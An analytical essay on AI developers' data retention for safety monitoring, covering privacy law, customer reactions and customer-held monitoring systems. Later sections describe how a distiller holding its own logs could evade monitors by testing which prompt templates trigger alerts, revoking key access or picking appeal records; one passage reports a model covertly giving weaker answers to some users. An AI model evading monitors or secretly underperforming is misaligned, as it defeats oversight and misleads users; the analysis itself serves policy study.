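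In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the companies suppose. Miller was writing about safety in general, not distillation. Just Security agrees that some sharing is presumably legal now, but argues that the uncertainty deters companies' lawyers. Guidance from federal agencies also wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law.

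A bill introduced on 23 July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would give companies a legal defence. Just Security's article supports the bill, and its writers advised the sponsors and had earlier written their own proposal. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address the risks the bill lists. They would also need internal controls on using what they learned for other purposes, a legal counterpart to Anthropic's safety-only promise. The clause on distillation covers only distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security, so a dispute between US rivals, like the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, would remain under ordinary competition law.

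The bill would also protect agreements to delay the development or release of models, which restrict competition much more than sharing a list of suspicious accounts does. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. By October the companies were seeking a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In April, however, it had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. A bill limited to sharing technical indicators would probably meet less resistance than one that also allowed joint delays.

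## How retention conflicts with customers' confidentiality and data-protection duties

Before June 2026, a company with zero data retention (ZDR) could assure its clients that Anthropic normally kept no copy of their documents. Under the June rule, it could still promise this for documents sent to older models, but not for those sent to Claude Fable 5. Using Fable 5 voided any zero-retention data processing agreement for that traffic, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), the research firm Forrester's advice to corporate buyers.

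ZDR had never covered every feature. Anthropic keeps jobs sent through its batch service for 29 days, and it keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It also warns customers with ZDR not to rely on the API to block such features. A firm that used the batch service to summarise letters would therefore have left copies with Anthropic, perhaps without realising it. The June rule was harder to overlook, because the API rejects requests to Fable 5 until an administrator turns retention on.

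### What a law firm has to change

Suppose a law firm in Dublin is defending a hospital against a negligence claim. The firm has ZDR, and its staff use an older Claude model to summarise the patient's medical records and look for weaknesses in the defence. One prompt might contain the patient's name, her diagnosis and a partner's opinion that the night doctor will make a poor witness. The firm now wants to use Fable 5 to check 6,000 pages of records for inconsistencies.

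An administrator can turn on retention in about a minute. The firm will need much longer to revise the documents that assumed ZDR:

| Document | Under ZDR | With retention |
|---|---|---|
| Terms agreed with the hospital | No AI supplier stores the file | The hospital has to agree to a change |
| Agreement with Anthropic | No storage after the answer | 30 days, or longer for flagged content |
| Record of data processing | No supplier copies to list | Needs a deletion period for Anthropic's copies |
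| Risk assessment for health data | Covers live processing | Must also cover storage and staff access |
| Plan for data breaches | Anthropic has little to lose | Must cover a breach at Anthropic |

If the hospital refuses, the firm has to keep that case on an older model and needs a reliable way to stop staff from sending the file to the wrong workspace.

Large companies made similar complaints when Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them about Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its system for keeping the monitored records in the customer's own cloud storage. They said that trusting another supplier with stored data meant notifying all their customers and updating contracts. They also had internal rules for storing and auditing such data.

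Many firms use AI through legal software, so the supplier may make the decision for the firm. Forrester warned that any supplier could switch on a Mythos-class model overnight, before its customers had assessed it. If the supplier had promised that no AI developer would store the firm's data, accepting Anthropic's terms would break that promise, and the firm might then break its own promise to the hospital without having changed anything. Anthropic has temporarily exempted internal applications, but it says a supplier needs separate terms to extend the exemption to its own customers.

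In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026), an attorney writing on a security company's website, called a supplier's quiet policy update "a compliance event". He also said that many organisations had wrongly assumed Anthropic was not retaining their Fable prompts. Direct customers with ZDR are unlikely to have made this mistake because, as he notes, Anthropic's servers reject their Fable requests. The mistake is more plausible for firms that use Claude through a supplier.

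### Applying the GDPR to a search for distillers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the firm's prompts because they contain personal data about the patient and the witnesses. However, the GDPR has no general ban on storing data for 30 days, and a company's proprietary data is often not personal data. Willing (2026) therefore goes too far in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* by writing that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR and other privacy rules. Whether the storage is lawful depends largely on why Anthropic stores the text.

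The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. The law firm is a controller. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its API, which is clearly right when it answers the firm's questions. But under Article 28, a processor that decides the purposes and means of some processing becomes a controller for that processing, whatever the contract says. Anthropic would be searching the firm's text for signs of distillation to protect its own model, which few customers would instruct it to do.

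Anthropic could reply that customers instruct it to monitor their traffic when they accept its terms, and that the GDPR requires processors to keep their services secure. This is a good answer when Anthropic is looking for misuse of API keys stolen from the customer, but a weaker one when it suspects the customer of distillation.

As a controller, Anthropic would need its own legal basis. The obvious candidate is legitimate interests, which has three tests, the first being whether the interest is legitimate. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a lawful commercial interest can be legitimate, and the GDPR mentions fraud prevention as an example. Anthropic could therefore pass this test without arguing that distillation is a safety problem.

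The second test, which is harder to pass, is whether the processing is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work about as well. Live classifiers, counts of flags and timing analysis can detect some distillation without stored text. Anthropic also had to approve each ZDR customer, so these customers were less likely to be distillers than unvetted users with disposable email addresses. Anthropic's best argument would be that it can search past traffic for a newly discovered pattern only if it has stored the text.

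Finally, Anthropic would have to weigh its interest in keeping the logs against the patient's interests. She probably has no agreement with Anthropic and would not expect it to hold her records. The effect on her is small if software scans the text and deletes it a month later, but larger if an employee reads it and Anthropic keeps it for two years.

Health data creates a separate obstacle because Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing it unless a listed exception applies, and the list does not include legitimate interests. The firm can rely on the exception for legal claims, which also covers Anthropic while it acts as the firm's processor. Anthropic might use the same exception for a suspected distiller's prompts if it planned to sue, but it could hardly use it to store every hospital's case files on the chance that one turned out to be evidence. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that one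 sensitive item can bring a whole block of data under the ban if the company collected it all together, which weakens any argument that Anthropic isn't looking for health data.

The principle of data minimisation allows a controller to process only the data it needs. API logs do badly on this because the customer sends the whole conversation with every request. If a lawyer asks 20 questions in one conversation, the 20 requests contain

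1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210

copies of her questions, and the opening one, which may contain the patient's history, appears 20 times. Anthropic could remove the duplicates or keep only vectors, though a vector made from a named patient's records may still be personal data.

Storage limitation, another GDPR principle, means keeping personal data no longer than the purpose requires. Anthropic has banned some distillers within two hours, which suggests that a short retention period could be enough, but Alibaba's campaign lasted three months, so a longer one may be needed. Khilar's detector provides some support for keeping data for about 30 days, since it compares each week's traffic with the previous four weeks, but it uses topic summaries and doesn't need the full text for that long.

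The legal position therefore differs between the purposes for which Anthropic might search the same log:

| Purpose of the search | Main beneficiary | Anthropic's likely role | Hardest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a stolen API key | The customer | Processor | Would metadata be enough? |
| Stopping hacking or extortion | Potential victims | Open to dispute | Is it proportionate to store everyone's text? |
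| Detecting distillation | Anthropic | Probably controller | What permits it to store health data? |

### Whether guarding against a competitor is a safety purpose

The GDPR also requires a company to specify its purposes when it collects data, and not to use the data later in ways incompatible with them. In June, Anthropic made a similar promise not to use the retained data for any purpose unrelated to safety. Whether it may search the logs for signs of distillation therefore depends partly on what "safety" covers.

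Anthropic first said that it kept the data "for trust and safety purposes", but by July it had changed this to "to support our safety work". Technology companies commonly use "trust and safety" to mean enforcing their rules against fraud and abuse, so the original wording covers fake accounts fairly naturally. "Safety work" at an AI company could also include research into how its models behave, so the new wording is broader in that respect and less clearly about enforcement.

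European regulators expect more detail than either phrase provides. In a 2013 opinion on the law that preceded the GDPR, they gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague on its own. Anthropic's help page makes its purpose more specific by giving jailbreaking, espionage and extortion as examples. These don't include distillation, and the general phrase may be too vague without them.

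The main argument for treating distillation as a safety problem, as Anthropic makes it, is that a distilled model is unlikely to retain the original's safeguards and that foreign developers could pass its abilities to military and surveillance agencies. Anthropic argues that the risk grows if they release the model for anyone to download. It also told customers on the day it launched Claude Fable 5 that it treated distillation as misuse. The launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, says that when classifiers detect a request related to "cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation", the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A customer who read this could reasonably have expected Anthropic to search the logs for distillation as well.

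Anthropic's contract prohibits much more than dangerous copying. A start-up that trains a customer-service chatbot on Claude's answers may break the same clause as a military supplier, even though the chatbot has no use as a weapon. Anthropic also argues that distillation undermines US export controls, but that argument is about preserving a national lead, which is a different aim from preventing misuse. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in 2025 for building a competing product, it offered to keep access open for safety evaluations, which shows that it treated competition and safety as separate matters in that case.

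A related dispute, over hidden limits on a model rather than over logs, broke out on the day Claude Fable 5 was released. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model, without telling users, gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for AI research.

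The same suspicion applies to the logs, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety and gains commercially from a broad definition. Even so, using false accounts to copy hacking skills into a model with no safeguards is a safety problem by any ordinary definition, whereas copying a polite chatbot's tone is a contract dispute. Anthropic often can't tell which it is dealing with until it has looked at the prompts, so the distinction is more useful for limiting how it uses the results than for limiting what it searches. It could remove much of the doubt about its stated purpose by adding distillation to the examples on its help page.

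### Patient data under HIPAA

If the hospital were in Boston, the US health privacy law HIPAA would apply. The law firm would be the hospital's "business associate", a company that handles patient data on its behalf. Before sending that data to Anthropic, the firm would need a business associate agreement (BAA), a contract that limits what Anthropic may do with it.

HIPAA is easier to reconcile with retention than the GDPR. It restricts how a business associate uses and discloses patient data, but doesn't require immediate deletion. A business associate agreement may also allow the associate to use the data for its own "proper management and administration", which could plausibly include looking for fraudulent accounts. The exact wording of Anthropic's agreement matters because, at least in a 2024 copy of its *Business Associate Agreement*, it overrides the company's ordinary terms wherever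 the two conflict.

The main difficulty comes from how Anthropic sets up its services. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists which combinations of product and retention setting the BAA covers:

| Set-up on Anthropic's own service | Retention | Covered by the BAA | Covered Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | ZDR | Yes | No |
| Ordinary API | 30 days | No | Yes |
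| HIPAA-ready API | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code for enterprises | ZDR | Yes | No |
| Claude Code for enterprises, with HIPAA settings | 30 days | Yes | Yes |

If the Boston firm, which has ZDR, turns on retention in one workspace of its ordinary API account, requests to Fable 5 will succeed, but the BAA will no longer cover that workspace. A lawyer could easily send a patient's records there by mistake, because the API shows no error, and the firm may then have violated HIPAA. To use Fable 5 with patient data, the firm needs a HIPAA-ready API organisation. That organisation can't also have ZDR, so a firm that wants both must run two organisations and keep track of which data belongs in each.

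OpenAI also adjusts retention for health customers. Both API products listed in its *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* are versions "with Modified Retention". HIPAA allows a developer to hold the data, so the practical question for hospitals and their suppliers is usually whether their particular set-up is covered.

### Legal privilege and bank rules

Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence, but the client can lose that protection by sharing them with outsiders. Storing a file with a supplier doesn't usually count as sharing it, and law firms have kept privileged documents in cloud systems for years. Storing one on Anthropic's servers for thirty days probably poses no greater risk to privilege in itself.

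Review of logs by people raises a bigger confidentiality problem than scanning by machine. In 2008 the New York State Bar Association said that lawyers could use email services that scanned messages by machine to choose advertisements, but that it would have reached the opposite conclusion if people had read the messages. Its opinion was about a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, which is broader than privilege. An automated search for distillation resembles the scanning that the association allowed, while review by Anthropic's staff is closer to the human reading that it would not have allowed.

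A law firm's ordinary work could also trigger such a review. The Dublin firm might check 6,000 pages by sending the same instructions with each page and asking Claude to explain its reasoning in full. The requests would be repetitive, numerous and focused on one skill, much like the distillation prompts that Anthropic described in February. A reviewer could quickly recognise them as legal work, but would have to read the privileged material to do so.

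Lutkus argues that lawyers must understand these risks because the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, including with technology. The rule doesn't forbid lawyers from using Fable 5, but those who use it for privileged work should know that Anthropic stores the text.

A month of storage is not unusual for banks, since US securities rules require broker-dealers to keep many business communications for at least three years. Banks care more about who holds the records and who can read them. US banking regulators say that a bank remains responsible for outsourced work, and EU rules in force since January 2025 require a bank's contracts with technology suppliers to state where the supplier will store data.

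Suppose an analyst at a bank asks Claude to value a company that one of the bank's clients secretly plans to buy. If the request is flagged, an Anthropic reviewer may learn about the takeover before the public does. EU rules against insider trading require the bank to list the people working for it who have access to such information, and it might have to add the reviewer. Anthropic's customers said that many of them are bound by rules about who may see privileged documents, non-public information or drug safety reports. They wanted their own staff, who already had the necessary training and clearance, to review any flags. Wells Fargo said of EFS: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

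### Breaches, staff access and court orders

Some risks arise only because the records exist. If the Dublin firm sends 400 requests a day and Anthropic deletes each one after 30 days, about 12,000 are stored at any time. An intruder who broke in for one afternoon could take them all. Under ZDR, the intruder would have to capture requests while Anthropic was processing them, and would get only that afternoon's requests. The firm would have to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

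Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't remove the risk from metadata. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, had obtained the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API users. No prompts or answers leaked. For a law firm, though, a record of hundreds of requests sent the night before a client announced a merger could be sensitive even without their contents.

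Some records also last much longer than 30 days. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the firm's requests and Anthropic keeps each of those for the full two years it allows itself. The firm would eventually have

400 × 0.001 × 730 = 292

innocent requests in the long-term store, each with the whole conversation up to that point. In June, Anthropic said it would keep data past 30 days if it was "part of a safety investigation", which suggests that someone had decided to investigate. Anthropic now says it is enough for automated systems to have flagged the data. Its page defining Covered Models still has the older wording.

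Staff at Anthropic could also misuse what they read. The company's record of who opened the data would help it discover the misuse afterwards but couldn't undo the harm.

A court can override a deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search its logs for evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased themselves. An API customer without zero data retention (ZDR) who sent a prompt in late April 2025 would have expected OpenAI to delete it by the end of May, but OpenAI had to keep it for months.

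*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the order did not affect customers with ZDR. If a court made a similar order against Anthropic today, it could cover the Dublin firm's requests to Fable 5 but not its requests to older models under ZDR.

Preserved records may later have to be disclosed. In November 2025 the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The conversations came from the consumer product, not the API. Removing names would do little to protect a case file, since the injury, hospital department and date could be enough to identify the patient.

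A lawsuit over distillation could also put customers' logs at risk. If Anthropic sued a company for distilling Claude, the company might argue that its traffic looked like that of many honest customers, and ask to see those customers' requests to prove it. The argument would be fair, since false positives are a real weakness of the detectors. A judge could restrict who saw the requests or allow only a sample, but the most useful records would still be those of customers who had done nothing wrong.

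Forrester also raised the possibility of government access. It noted that 30 days is also the period in a White House executive order under which developers voluntarily share new models with the government before release, and said that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had therefore become "adjacent concepts". The connection is weak because the order is about testing models before release, and the shared 30-day period is not evidence that the government can read customers' prompts. Authorities can demand stored records through ordinary legal process regardless of the order.

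### How customers reacted

Microsoft was the best-known company to restrict Fable 5. On 10 June, the day after the launch, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that the model was missing from the version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that Microsoft's employees use. Other Claude models remained available there because they operated under zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the new retention requirements, and Reuters reported that the concerns were about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* also noted a competitive concern, that text flagged by Anthropic's systems could become accessible to a rival during an investigation.

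Meanwhile, Microsoft was selling the model to its own customers. Its subsidiary GitHub (2026) told Copilot users that Fable 5 required data retention for Anthropic's safety classifiers. The two decisions are consistent, because each customer can decide whether to expose its own data, while Microsoft's employees handle other companies' data. It is hard to tell how long Microsoft would have held out, because on 12 June Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone to comply with a US export-control directive and did not restore access until 1 July.

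The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because retention would have exposed its private questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. Such a test loses much of its value if the questions leak, even if Anthropic never trains on them. The article also says many businesses declined to use the model, but gives no number.

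Some security chiefs supported Anthropic. An early version of the June help page, copied by a Hacker News user, quoted Fermin Serna, security chief at the data company Databricks, who said "We strongly support" the initiative to introduce the new safeguards. It also quoted the security chief of the payments company Stripe, who said that Anthropic was setting a strong standard by being open about how it handled and retained data, but didn't say that Stripe wanted Anthropic to hold its records. Anthropic removed both quotations within about a day. When Anthropic announced EFS, Stripe said the new system would let it use the models while keeping its conversation logs in its own cloud account, which suggests that it preferred this arrangement.

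Anthropic says the companies it worked with generally understood why retention was useful for security, but that many found it difficult to use models that required it. Anthropic chose those companies and published only favourable comments on EFS, so the sample is not representative. Still, its account fits the public record better than the idea that customers simply rejected monitoring, because most of the published objections are about Anthropic holding the data and its staff being able to read it.

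Anthropic's strongest argument to customers is that monitoring can protect them from thieves who use their accounts or API keys. Metadata would often be enough to catch these thieves. If the Dublin firm's key suddenly sends 40,000 requests a day from another continent, Anthropic can tell something is wrong without reading them. Content becomes more useful when the thief works slowly or from inside the firm's own network.

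Retained content could even protect the firm from a false accusation of distillation. If a reseller stole the firm's API key, a distiller's requests could arrive under the firm's name. The stored prompts would help to clear the firm if they were thousands of programming exercises and the firm had only ever asked about medical negligence. A log on the firm's own servers could serve the same purpose, provided that it also captured the thief's requests.

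## Monitoring when the developer does not hold the customer's content

If the customer keeps the log on its own servers, the developer holds much less data that an intruder could steal or a court could order it to preserve, but it needs a new way to search the log. OpenAI and Anthropic released systems for this in the second half of 2026. In both systems, software analyses records that the customer stores, and the developer's staff do not see the text. Neither company presented its system as a defence against distillation.

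### From August to November 2026

OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August, when it was testing the system with early customers. Its existing safeguards for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) scored each request separately. The new system would compare related requests, which OpenAI said would let it keep offering ZDR. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI promised a white paper for September.

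Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, after news of it had leaked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks had spent months working on it with Anthropic. In the meantime, Anthropic allowed some customers to use Fable models with ordinary ZDR, which meant doing without the stored records it had called essential weeks earlier. It still ran live classifiers on their traffic and reserved the right to withdraw the offer in response to misuse.

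OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. OpenAI has also produced the white paper, since it now refers customers to one of the paper's appendices. Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The beta is still limited to eligible organisations, and filling in the application form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page does not guarantee access.

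These systems have changed the meaning of ZDR. Anthropic now calls its original arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR". Nobody had to keep a conversation under the original arrangement once Claude had answered. With EFS ZDR, Anthropic stores nothing, but the customer has to keep a copy that it might not otherwise have made.

### One record under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Suppose a bank with EFS asks Claude Fable 5.2 to look for weaknesses in its payment software. The bank has already set up a storage area in its own Amazon or Google cloud account, decided who may open it, and turned on a log of every access.

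Anthropic's live classifiers score the request and Fable answers it. The prompt and answer then go to the bank's storage as what Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data". *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Exchanges that Anthropic's systems flag may be an exception. Anthropic allows itself to keep these for up to two years under a heading that covers every arrangement, but the text below the heading mentions only ZDR and HIPAA.

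The bank encrypts the records with its own key. Anthropic's software cannot find patterns in text it cannot decrypt, so the bank has to let the software use the key. The bank can revoke that access. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains how such keys work for data that Anthropic stores. Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour after the customer disables its key, and it cannot recover the data at all if the customer deletes the key.

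An automated system then analyses a rolling window of the bank's traffic. Anthropic says the system looks for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. It can also detect AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. At the bank, it might detect that the same login was used to ask about the payment software on Monday and, on Thursday, to ask how to copy customer records without setting off an alarm.

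The system reports this in a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor responses. The bank's security team can fetch the case from its storage or through an API, and load it into the program that collects alerts from its other systems. The team opens the stored records to find out what the user wrote. No Anthropic employee has to review anything. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what, if anything, its own staff see of a case.

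If the bank used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent service, Amazon or Google would run the monitoring, and the data would stay in that provider's environment. Microsoft Foundry was not yet part of the beta in November.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the bank pays its cloud provider for storing, writing and reading the records and for moving them out of the cloud. If the bank sends a million requests a month and each record takes up 50 kilobytes, the month's records total 50 gigabytes. Storing them for a month would cost $1 at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte. If Anthropic's software reread all of them every day from outside the cloud, the transfers would cost $135 a month at 9 cents per gigabyte. The bill depends mainly on how often the software reads the records, but even $135 is small for a company that sends a million requests a month.

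### What stops working

Some features of Claude's API need Anthropic to store data, so they conflict with EFS:

| Feature | Under EFS |
|---|---|
| Batch processing, for large jobs that can wait | Refuses new jobs |
| Claude Managed Agents, which runs long tasks on Anthropic's servers | Does not run |
| Message threads, which save resending a conversation | The API rejects some requests |
| Structured outputs, which force answers into a set format | Off for Covered Models if the customer uses its own key |
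| File uploads and code execution | Still work, but outside EFS |

File uploads and code execution are the most likely to surprise a customer, because the API gives no warning about these either. Losing batch processing would also slightly inconvenience a distiller, since harvesting answers is a large job that can wait, though the distiller could send the same requests one at a time.

### One record under Private Safety Processing

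OpenAI's system stores less. According to Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, it saves an exchange only if a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. The system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage, where it expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete the record earlier. OpenAI keeps an index entry and the record's location. If the customer uses its own encryption key, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its key alone.

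When the automated system finds a pattern of misuse, OpenAI learns only its category and severity, and may use these to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate using its own records. If the customer appeals, it can choose to show OpenAI some of the content.

| | EFS | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges stored | Apparently all | Referred ones and a sample |
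| Customer's storage | Amazon or Google | Amazon or Microsoft |
| Customer receives | A case without the text | The full alert |
| Developer's staff receive | Not explained in the announcement | Category and severity |

Private Retention, the version in which OpenAI holds the encrypted records itself, works only with OpenAI's main text services, not with image generation, speech or embeddings. The version with customer-held storage has the usual limits of ZDR, so it does not protect saved conversations, batch jobs or uploaded files.

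Storing a selection of exchanges suits an attack that includes at least one suspicious step, but it is less suitable for distillation, where almost every request looks ordinary. The classifiers would refer few of them, so most of the evidence would have to come from the sample. Suppose that OpenAI samples 1% of requests and later discovers a template that a distiller has been using. An account that used the template 200 times would have a

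1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

chance of having left at least one record. For an account that used it four times, the average per user in the campaign that OpenAI reported in July, the chance is only about 4%. Statistical tests would suffer too. By Khilar's square-root rule, a 1% sample gives a signal one-tenth as strong as the full traffic would.

### Whether the monitors look for distillation

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their systems, neither listed distillation among the things its system looks for. Anthropic does not mention it in its current data retention documentation either. OpenAI did mention people who repeatedly probe safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and distillers do both, but the example it gave reporters was a cyberattack.

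Anthropic introduced its list of signals with the word "including", so it could easily add distillation to the list. It already has a live classifier for distillation on Fable, and under EFS its software can apparently read the full text of a customer's recent traffic, so searching that traffic for repeated templates or unusual mixes of questions would be technically possible.

A customer might find it hard to tell whether the monitoring software had started such a search. Remote attestation could help, since it lets a customer check cryptographically which program is running on someone else's computer. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, presents it as a stronger guarantee than a written policy but lists software updates among the remaining challenges. A bank that has approved last month's program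 needs to know what changed in this month's, and an update that improves cyberattack detection could also add a test for distillation.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, likewise thinks that building such systems is feasible and that the hard part is verifying them. The Chinese trade site CBINEWS reported his comments in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

### When the customer is the distiller

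Both systems send the alert to the customer, on the assumption that the customer wants to stop the misuse. That is sensible if a thief has stolen the bank's API key. It also holds for many companies that build products on Claude, since the distiller may be one of their users. Cognition, which sells an AI programmer, praised EFS and said that "customer data and identities never leave our side". If one of its users were harvesting Claude's answers, only Cognition could trace the account.

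If the customer itself is harvesting answers, it learns from the alert that some of its requests were flagged and can look up which ones. It could then send several versions of a template, see which ones produce alerts, and use the others. One lab has already probed Claude's live filters in this way.

A distiller that holds the records controls the evidence, and could withdraw the software's access to it or delete the encryption key. The developer would notice that its monitoring had stopped and could cut the customer off, but it might never learn what the records contained.

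The distiller could also choose which records to share in an appeal. From 50,000 requests, it could pick out the 500 that look most like ordinary work. OpenAI might be able to prevent this by using its index to ask for particular records at random. If 10% of the stored records came from harvesting, a random 30 would include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

A customer's refusal to hand over its logs would look suspicious, but a law firm with privileged files would have good reason to refuse.

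The one clear advantage of Private Safety Processing here is that it gives OpenAI a signal the customer can't suppress. But the category and severity in that signal would not be enough to tell a distiller from an evaluator. OpenAI could move the customer to Safety Retention to read the text, but only to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It would also have to give written notice first, which would let a distiller stop before anyone could read its prompts.

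Few distillers are likely to have these arrangements, because both companies approve customers before offering them. The most likely exceptions are an established company that openly buys access, as OpenAI did from Anthropic until 2025, and a shell company like the one Anthropic says MiniMax set up, if it passed the checks.

### Comparing sealed records across customers

A distiller might also spread its requests over many customers' accounts, for example by using two dozen products built on Claude. Each customer's records would then contain only a small part of the campaign. In its announcement, Anthropic says effective detection has to connect activity "across time and accounts", but it does not specify whether it means the accounts of one customer or of many.

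Anthropic could still compare encrypted records across customers if its software is allowed to read them. The software could turn each customer's records into vectors, compare the vectors, and then delete them. Customers would have to agree to let the software combine their data with that of other companies, possibly including competitors. Anthropic also couldn't include traffic from Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent service unless Amazon and Google took part.

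A less intrusive method is to combine scores instead of text. In the invented example of 24 accounts that send 667 queries each, every account scores z ≈ 1.3, too little to raise an alarm on its own. Suppose that each account belongs to a different customer, and that the software reports only its score. The developer can combine the scores with

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₂₄) / √24 ≈ 6.3,

which is as strong as the evidence from pooling all 16,000 queries. If Anthropic, Amazon and Google each monitored eight of the accounts and didn't share the results, each would reach only about 3.7.

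For this to work, the software has to report weak scores. Both systems are designed to send alerts, and a system that sends one only when z passes 3 would report none of the 24 accounts. The developer also needs to know which accounts to combine, because among thousands of honest customers some group of 24 will have high scores by chance. Shared payment cards or synchronised timing could identify the group. The scores also have to measure the same kind of deviation, such as a shift towards programming exercises, or their sum will have no clear meaning.

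### What the developer still has

Live classifiers detect requests for protected reasoning regardless of where the records are stored. Anthropic keeps the classifier results even under zero data retention (ZDR), so it can count each account's attempts.

The developer also keeps metadata, which can reveal bursts of traffic and linked accounts. Token counts may hint at what the requests are for. A lab that uses Claude to grade its student model might send 2,000 tokens per request and get back 10, while a lab that collects worked solutions might send 60 and get back 1,500. However, a company that moderates online comments would have the same pattern as the grader, and one that generates product descriptions would look like the collector.

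Eligibility checks screen customers before they send any requests. They should exclude most accounts with disposable email addresses and invented names, and they give the developer a real company to question or sue. They are much less useful against a dishonest employee, a stolen key or a distiller who uses an approved customer's product.

### Keeping less than the text

Gogia also pointed out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. That information doesn't have to include the text, and developers already keep some traces of requests under ZDR. Anthropic briefly holds hashes of long prompts in memory to avoid processing the same prompt twice. An optional diagnostic feature also briefly retains hashes and estimated token counts to compare one request with the next. Anthropic keeps this data to run its service, not to search for misuse.

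A developer that wanted to monitor customers without storing their text could choose between several kinds of trace:

| What the developer keeps | Use against a pattern discovered later | What an intruder could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier scores | Almost none | What kind of misuse the developer suspected |
| Hashes of phrases | Finds exact copies | Any phrase the intruder can guess |
| One embedding per request | Finds similar requests | Possibly most of a short text |
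| One average embedding per account | Finds changes of subject | The account's general subjects |
| Written summaries | Finds what the summary happened to mention | The gist of the work |

Scores reveal the least but are also the least flexible, because they record only what the classifier was looking for at the time.

Embeddings, the vectors that represent a text's meaning, would allow the developer to run the detector that Liu and colleagues published in June, but they can also reveal a great deal about the text. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. The model repeatedly embeds its guess, compares the result with the original embedding, and corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and 89% of patients' full names from the embeddings of short extracts from clinical notes.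 It was much less successful at reproducing longer passages word for word, and most API requests are longer than 32 tokens. Even so, a hospital's lawyers should treat a stored embedding of a patient's record as confidential.

In the same study, adding a little random noise to each embedding made recovery much harder and had little effect on search quality. The June detector would probably tolerate such noise because it compares averages over 1,500 queries. But an intruder might train a better recovery model on noisy embeddings, so adding noise is weaker protection than deleting the embeddings.

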